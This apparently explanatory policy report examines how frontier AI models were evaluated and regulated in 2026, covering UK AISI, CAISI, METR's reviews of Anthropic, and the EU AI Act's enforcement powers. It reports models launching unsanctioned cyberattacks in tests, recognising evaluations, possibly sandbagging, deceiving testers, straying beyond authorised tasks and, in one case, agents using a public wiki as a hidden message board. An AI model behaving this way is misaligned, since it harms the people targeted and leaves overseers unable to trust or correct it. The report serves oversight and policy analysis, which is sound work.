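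A written rule that a test should be offline isn't enough either, so somebody has to check the connection itself before the test starts, and evaluators need complete records of every run. An outside partner's misconfigured evaluations caused the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four. Anthropic came across the missing records while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. A wider search of some 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

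### When the model recognises the test

After the July incident, the UK AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, AISI published the results of replaying the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic suggested that better training had contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models attacked less because they had recognised the test, XenoSpectrum reports.

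Whether a model recognised the test matters a great deal for a claim about its behaviour. If it did, good conduct reveals little about its conduct elsewhere, and bad conduct is harder to interpret because the model may have thought it was in an exercise. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That is a good reason to investigate, but the rate in actual use may be different.

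Test recognition undermines findings about capability less than findings about behaviour. A model doesn't gain the skill to break into a network by recognising a test of hacking, so a genuine success still counts. The model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes failures less informative, but they were already weak evidence. An authority that relies on a successful attack can therefore largely ignore test recognition, while a developer that relies on a clean record of behaviour has to account for it.

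It is getting difficult for evaluators to disguise their tests. In April 2026 AISI put an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the people running it and worked out a timeline of some of their research. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

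### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's report of 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July, contains a good example of a finding that depends on evidence about behaviour. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

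On 20 October METR published an outside review of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". After METR agreed to the review, Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, but METR did not get that access for this review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

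The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgments are compatible because there are three reasons a model might not cause a catastrophe: it may be unable to, it may have no inclination to, or people and software may stop it in time. Anthropic argues for all three to some degree in its report. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. If a model can't do catastrophic damage, the risk is low even if nobody knows what it would do with greater capabilities.

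That is a reasonable basis for a verdict about July 2026, but not about the next model, because each gain in capability weakens METR's main reason. The verdict also rests on an upper bound on capability, which tests establish less securely than a lower bound. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities (abilities they could use without being noticed) than it believes. An authority that read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would not learn that this agreement doesn't extend to later models.

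The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the published one, and these led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read the published report would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the examples private, since descriptions of what monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. But those reasons do not justify withholding the examples from a regulator, and an authority that can issue an information demand should ask for the unredacted report before it relies on the public one.

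### Findings that an authority can use

An authority may have to defend its order against a developer that employs better-paid experts, so it needs findings that a second team could reproduce. That team would need the exact version of the model and the original test's budget, tools and scoring rules. Evaluators can put dangerous details in a confidential annex, as long as the authority and its own experts can read it. Anyone with the skill and money can repeat a test of a model whose weights are public, but to repeat a test of a closed model, the second team needs its own access.

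Giving an evaluator more access doesn't necessarily make its findings easier for others to check. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It also includes a table of the important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss, so an authority at least knows what to ask for.

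Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. When a rule depends on a threshold, the authority needs the estimate and its range as well as the developer's opinion on whether the threshold has been crossed.

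An authority can judge what an order could achieve by comparing the model with others. UK AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Two Chinese models that anybody can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withdrawing one of those older closed models would therefore do little to keep its level of hacking ability away from criminals. The equal budgets make the comparison fair in one respect, but newer models tend to gain more from extra compute, so a test at 2.5 million tokens may understate how far ahead the latest ones are.

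Finally, the evaluator should state how severe the problem is, including what harm it could cause, how much skill an attacker would need and how many people it could affect. A count doesn't show this, since AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions ranged from minor breaches to the attack on the software project. The institute assessed each for its potential to do real harm. Safeguard tests need the same assessment, and a proposed severity scale for bypasses would give evaluators common terms for it. "The testers got past the safeguard" could describe a trick that produces rude jokes or one that produces working attack code on request. An official who can't tell which it was has no basis for choosing between requesting a fix and ordering the developer to withdraw the model.

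## Judging the evaluators: skill, money and freedom to speak

Few authorities can repeat a test of a closed model, so an official who relies on a finding also relies on the people who produced it. The official should ask who pays them, who chose them, who is likely to employ them next, who can stop them from publishing, and who can dismiss their leader.

Payment is the most obvious source of bias, but who chooses the evaluator can matter just as much. If developers may pick from a list of approved auditors, those auditors have a reason to be lenient even when a public fund pays them. Future employment is harder to control. Few people can test frontier models well, and developers pay them best, so many evaluators have worked for a company they now test or may want to work for one later. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring a firm from auditing a listed company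 whose finance chief was on the firm's audit team for that company within the past year.

The usual answers differ among four kinds of evaluator:

| | Developer's own team | Government institute | Nonprofit, such as METR or Apollo Research | Paid auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers | Mostly donors | Usually the developer |
| Who chooses it | The developer | The government, but the developer may refuse access | It picks its own subjects, but needs the developer's consent | Usually the developer |
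| Who may employ its staff next | The same developer or a rival | Often a developer | Often a developer | Another auditor or a developer |
| Who can stop publication | The developer | Ministers and senior officials | The developer, if the terms of access allow it | The developer, if the contract allows it |
| Who can dismiss its head | The developer's chief executive | Ministers or the White House | Its board | Its owners |

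A developer's own testers have the best access to its model but the least independence. Because a company has little to gain from inventing faults in its own model, a bad result from its testers is usually believable, while a reassuring one needs outside support. Claims that the model is dangerously powerful are an exception, because they can also serve as advertising.

Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people, can turn down work they dislike. Their main weakness is that they depend on developers for access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report. It removed nothing, but a group that hopes to see the next model has a reason to phrase its criticism gently. Donors may push the other way, since people who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger. The funding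 of the harshest critics therefore deserves scrutiny too.

A paid auditor depends on its client for the next contract. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A licence helps if someone other than the client can revoke it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft American bill that would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

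Government institutes don't depend on developers' money in this way. But the politicians who fund them usually also want AI companies to invest and grow, and can interfere with the institutes in ways that no developer can.

### The British and American institutes

UK AISI and CAISI do similar work with very different resources. In July 2026 Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, put CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure.

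Both ratios can be right. The research spending plans of Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) give UK AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. For the current year the best comparison is probably $80 million with $15 million, a little over five to one. The British budget is flat in cash terms until 2030, so inflation will reduce what it buys.

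On its website, AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. If AISI does have more than three times as many staff as CAISI, CAISI probably has a few dozen people. The difference in computing power may matter as much as the difference in staff, since a tester with a small token budget can badly underestimate what a model can do.

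Developers give the British institute, AISI, more credit than CAISI in their model reports. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These credits are better evidence of skill than praise from AISI's own government, such as the minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities. They are still an imperfect measure, because developers decide whose help to acknowledge and CAISI may report sensitive findings privately. AISI also had the advantage of early access to Mythos and Fable. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that it was one of very few testers able to examine them before their launch.

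The British institute is clearly richer, but its independence from politicians is less obvious. In July 2026 the government announced that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In August the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024, and the science department on investment and AI until August, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led governance work at OpenAI and became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025).

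These connections help findings reach ministers quickly. They could also make it awkward to publish bad news about a company that ministers are courting. Parliament has had less success getting the institute's attention. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away.

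### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. It had a conflict of interest before anybody interfered with it, because part of its job is to promote the industry whose products it tests. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said CAISI's focus areas included supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy. By October the centre had a new name, and its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

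In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still going through the hiring process. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic had recently refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

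In May the department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The deletion made it harder for outsiders to find out whose models CAISI could examine, though it doesn't show that the agreements ended.

In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials carry out a new executive order. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before that month's export order, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the order, even though it came from CAISI's own department.

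The pause was for national security reasons, as concern grew that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's abilities could show an attacker which model to use and how to get the most out of it, so there is a good case for keeping some details secret.

The case for stopping the reports altogether is weaker. UK AISI had already published results on Mythos in April. CAISI's pause was also only partial. It has released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, and in July it reported jointly with UK AISI that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The weights of both models are public, so an attacker could act on these reports more easily than on a report about a closed American model. A wish to hide the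 abilities of American models from foreign rivals would fit this pattern better than a fear of misuse.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also described the executive order, which assigned classified tests of models' hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Budd argued that the NSA and CAISI should work together, and that CAISI's published research on security flaws in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid them.

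On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. Axios quotes an official saying his appointment was always temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

The second letter came on 13 August from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the Democratic members of a committee on competition with China's Communist Party. Their senior member, Ro Khanna, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the leadership changes, the deleted agreements and the block on publication. He also complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own plan required it to study them. Like Budd, Khanna based much of his case on competition with China, probably the argument for public testing with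 the widest appeal in Congress.

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the White House attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By 8 November CAISI officials were reporting informally to the White House and the centre still had no permanent head, according to ABC News. Critics feared officials would soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen. A tester close to the president is more likely to reach someone who can act on its findings, but the public has less reason to believe them.

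CAISI is still publishing. On its news page, NIST invites comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extent to which a model improves what people can do. The guidance is useful to other evaluators, but it doesn't show what a particular American model can do.

### Why the strongest evaluators rarely have enforcement power

UK AISI and METR are among the strongest outside evaluators of frontier models, but neither can order a developer to do anything. The AI Office can order a model off the EU market, but its evaluation team is small. A common explanation is that developers speak more freely to bodies that cannot punish them. An engineer can discuss a weakness with UK AISI without worrying that the notes will be used to justify a fine.

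Events in September 2026 don't fit this explanation well. The White House's request that developers hold new models back from UK AISI reportedly came from Cairncross's office. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that it applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. UK AISI's lack of enforcement power did not protect its access. The American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, yet it still expected to see new models first. ENISA cannot fine a developer either, and it waited months for Mythos. Developers may well prefer a tester without powers when the choice is theirs, but their home government's wishes can matter more.

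Pay and hiring rules are a second possible explanation. UK AISI can pay technical staff double the ordinary civil-service rate, while the AI Office offers short contracts. CAISI doesn't fit this explanation well. Its budget is far smaller than UK AISI's, yet Transformer writes that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. A regulator can also have both enforcement power and good pay, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It can punish companies, and it pays its staff more than the ordinary federal scale. Pay rules may explain why a particular regulator lacks skilled staff, but legislators can change those rules without taking away the regulator's powers.

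Knowledge about a model begins inside the company. The developer can study a model for months before anyone else sees it, and it decides which records to keep. But outsiders sometimes learn things the developer has missed, such as the vulnerabilities credited to AISI. Medicines pose a bigger problem for this explanation. Knowledge about a new drug also begins inside a company, yet the US Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug. It can do this because the company has to produce convincing evidence before the sale. Frontier developers in the EU, the US and the UK don't need that kind of approval to release a model.

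Timing may explain as much as any of this. Governments can set up a testing institute by administrative decision, as Britain and the United States did in 2023. Powers to punish companies usually need legislation, which takes longer and attracts more opposition. The European Commission could not use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026, so the institutes had almost three years to recruit staff and build relationships with developers before it could begin enforcement.

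### When the developer is both tester and authority

Only the developer can both examine its model without permission and change it without a legal fight. OpenAI used both powers on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

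An outside body would have found this much harder. UK AISI could have reported the deception but could not have delayed the release, and the European Commission would have had to show that the finding met a legal condition for acting. OpenAI's testers only had to persuade their own management. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether the model had met it, so the same management could have lowered the standard or accepted the risk.

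Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause under certain conditions whatever its competitors did. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. A serious argument in the company's favour is that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, in which case the pause makes nobody safer. Anthropic still showed restraint in April, when it held Mythos back from general release, but that decision depended on what the company thought best at the time. Outsiders have little to rely on if a company can withdraw its own promises.

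An authority can still make some use of internal testing. It can ask the developer to put its release standard in writing before the tests begin and to explain any later change. It should also ask for the results of models that passed. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is easy to believe because it delayed a product the company wanted to sell, but a regulator has more reason to worry about a model that only just met the standard.

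## Finding who can compel: the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's test results, examine the model itself and order the developer to take it off the market. The Commission uses these powers through the AI Office. Member states enforce other parts of the Act, but on general-purpose models they mainly advise, through a joint body called the AI Board.

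Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission can add models with comparable capabilities or impact. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are too recent to qualify for that later deadline.

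### From dialogue to withdrawal

The Commission has four tools, which it would normally use in this order:

| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | What the provider can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | The AI Office and the provider, by agreement | Anything, since taking part is voluntary |
| Information demand (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | The Commission | The deadline |
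| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | The deadline and the independence of outside experts |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | A breach of the provider's duties, or a serious systemic risk | The Commission | The need for the measure, including by offering commitments instead |

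A provider can also challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission hopes to settle most matters through dialogue. In an official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues began a year before the AI Office could compel anyone. A provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will belong to the most advanced class, so the AI Office can start asking questions before launch. But the provider decides how much to say, and it is hard for outsiders to see what the talks achieve.

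The European Commission can demand information from a provider without suspecting it of wrongdoing. According to the Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Refusing to answer seems to carry less immediate risk than answering falsely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a request goes unanswered, the Commission can send a second, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. EU competition law has a similar two-stage procedure, which begins with a "simple request", the term the AI Office used in its first letters.

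*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two separate grounds. It can check compliance if the information from the provider was insufficient. If the model has systemic risk, the Office can also investigate risks at EU level, even if it has not asked for documents first. It must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's approval.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can require access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's sessions, which addresses a serious weakness of remote testing. Few voluntary agreements are likely to offer as much.

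The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could count against the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models, such as METR, because they usually get that experience under agreements with developers. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection clearly proves that the expert fails the criteria. A provider would therefore find it hard to delay an evaluation just by objecting to the experts.

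According to Christoph, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article uses the word "requesting" for these measures, but a provider that refuses can be fined, so a request works as a corrective order. The provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases, where companies often promise to change their conduct and the regulator never formally finds a breach.

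Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if it has carried out an evaluation under Article 92 that raised serious and substantiated concern. A report from UK AISI could justify opening such an evaluation but could not replace it. Article 93 sets no comparable condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. These steps only have to be necessary and appropriate, so the article, read literally, would let the Commission recall a model without having evaluated it. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

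In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including stopping a model from reaching the market. It must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it must also have found an apparent breach of the Act. If a provider had met all its duties and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

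### How outside findings reach the AI Office

Under *Article 90* of the Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may then use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board, but it isn't obliged to.

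"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, and the panel may rely on information it has gathered itself, so a published UK AISI test could be enough. Winning the vote may be harder, because an alert needs a majority of all the members, which is 31 if every seat is filled. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of the members, or 20 people, support the request. The AI Office may refuse that request, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel has no right of its own to examine a model, so it will often rely on what others have chosen to publish.

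No alert had become public by early December 2026. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to use alerts to monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

The AI Office can also receive information through channels other than alerts. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The whistleblower tool may be more useful than the panel for some kinds of failure, because an employee can report that managers ignored a test result, which no outside expert would learn by testing the finished model.

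The Code of Practice brings in external evaluators earlier. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They don't have to if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model for research after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories include any available reports from external evaluators in their own reports to the AI Office.

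This gives findings a regular route to an authority, which UK AISI's voluntary tests lack. But the provider still chooses who tests the model before release, and there are so few qualified evaluators that it could plausibly say it had found none. Signing the Code is also optional, since a company can show compliance in another way. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that companies that refuse to sign should expect more information requests.

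### The first four months of enforcement

On 26 August, two days after the AI Office's first formal demands, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. These questions cover much more than the results of any single test. The answers about access, for example, could show the Commission which favourable findings are based on a few days of testing through a public interface.

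The Commission also approached more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives that figure for all the requests across the United States, Europe and Asia, which can make the safety inquiry sound larger than it was. Virkkunen did not say how many companies had received the safety questions. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. This makes sense for a small office, but it meant that receiving a formal demand in August did not reliably show whose models worried the Commission most.

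By September, incidents were taking up more of the Commission's attention. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about this one for weeks. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

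The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that it has ordered an evaluation under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93 from any provider. It could open proceedings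 towards a fine without doing either. The case might then depend on whether the companies assessed their risks properly, and the Commission could try to prove its case from documents alone.

Such a case would also have to get past the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because the incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc's article, the Commission would likely answer that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks weaker for an unreleased model than for one that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it, because the provider of a model on sale already had a duty to manage its risks. If the exemption covers such incidents, the Commission has no power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, when safeguards are off and only the developer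 is watching.

### What the AI Office can find out for itself

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission official in July, the AI Office had 145 staff across six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. That leaves 73 in the other four teams. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if everyone in the safety and compliance teams supervised these models, and all 38 new posts were added for the same work, the total would be 110.

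The office's staff shortage has become more serious as its responsibilities have grown. It now also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms. Staff who could be testing a frontier model may instead have to check whether a chatbot tells users that it is a chatbot.

The office has some outside help. In July it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. It can draw on the scientific panel, and ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity. The office can also keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without a new selection each time, which should save weeks once the list exists. But officials from the same small teams still have to tell hired evaluators what to test and be able to recognise a poor result.

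For now the AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. The power to fine a company for a misleading answer helps only if somebody notices that it is misleading. A small team could usefully repeat a few of the tests that providers report, without telling them in advance which ones. If the results differed, the office would have a reason to look harder at the provider's other documents.

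### Dialogue first, or early use of the powers

The Commission's preference for dialogue has practical advantages. Engineers can explain a problem in an afternoon that lawyers might take months to write down, and a provider that fixes a fault voluntarily doesn't go to court over it. The office has a few dozen specialists, so it could not run many contested cases at once.

Critics worry that companies will stop taking the Commission's powers seriously if it doesn't use them. In a letter sent before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged it to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Christoph makes a similar argument about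 the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law's main duties took effect. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the rules more seriously.

That precedent suggests the Commission can gain credibility without punishing anyone if companies see a case moving forward. By this standard, its first four months were respectable. It sent demands within weeks, and when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed too little, it moved from voluntary disclosure to compulsion. But the demands to those two companies came only after the incidents, the kind of delay Touzet had warned about. If friendly contact lets companies avoid formal questions, they have a reason to keep talking even if they say nothing useful. How the Commission handles the replies from OpenAI and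 Anthropic will be a better test. If the replies are incomplete and it just sends more questions, other providers will reasonably conclude that it is reluctant to evaluate a model.

American pressure makes it harder for the Commission to take a tough decision. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. If the Commission avoided a case because of such pressure, it could easily describe its caution as a preference for dialogue, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

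### When a model stays out of the EU

The Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Stan explains that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Commission can send its demands to that representative without going through an American court. But it has leverage over foreign companies mainly because they want European customers.

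A company that gives up EU customers for a particular model largely escapes the Act's duties for that model. The Commission can't withdraw a model that nobody offers in the EU, and it would have a weak basis for demanding access to test it. But giving a model to even a handful of European companies could bring it under the Act, which counts any supply for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. If the developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, so it would have to answer for a model it did not train and may know little about.

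Withholding a model from the EU can also leave Europeans worse off, because their security teams can't use it to find weaknesses while an attacker elsewhere can still use it against them. The threat of exclusion from the market works best against risks that come with selling a product in the EU, and much less well against risks from a model that somebody steals or uses from abroad.

The Commission still has some influence if the company sells other models in the EU. It can ask how the company secures and monitors those models, and may learn a good deal about practices that also apply to the model the company has withheld. But to test the withheld model, the AI Office would probably need the developer's consent, as ENISA did with Mythos.

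## Finding who can compel: the United States

No federal statute in the United States lets a public body examine a frontier model and keep it off the market because it is dangerous. Federal officials who want to compel a developer have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, and that law determines what they must show and what they can order. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about frontier models, but these mainly require developers to disclose information. Courts can both obtain information and order changes, but they are slow.

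### Federal laws written for other purposes

| Law | Who uses it | What it can demand | Trigger | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce Department | Records and licence applications | Officials judge that foreign access would harm national security or foreign policy | No foreign access without a licence |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president, through departments | Reports, documents and testimony | The government needs the information or the goods for national defence | Priority for government orders |
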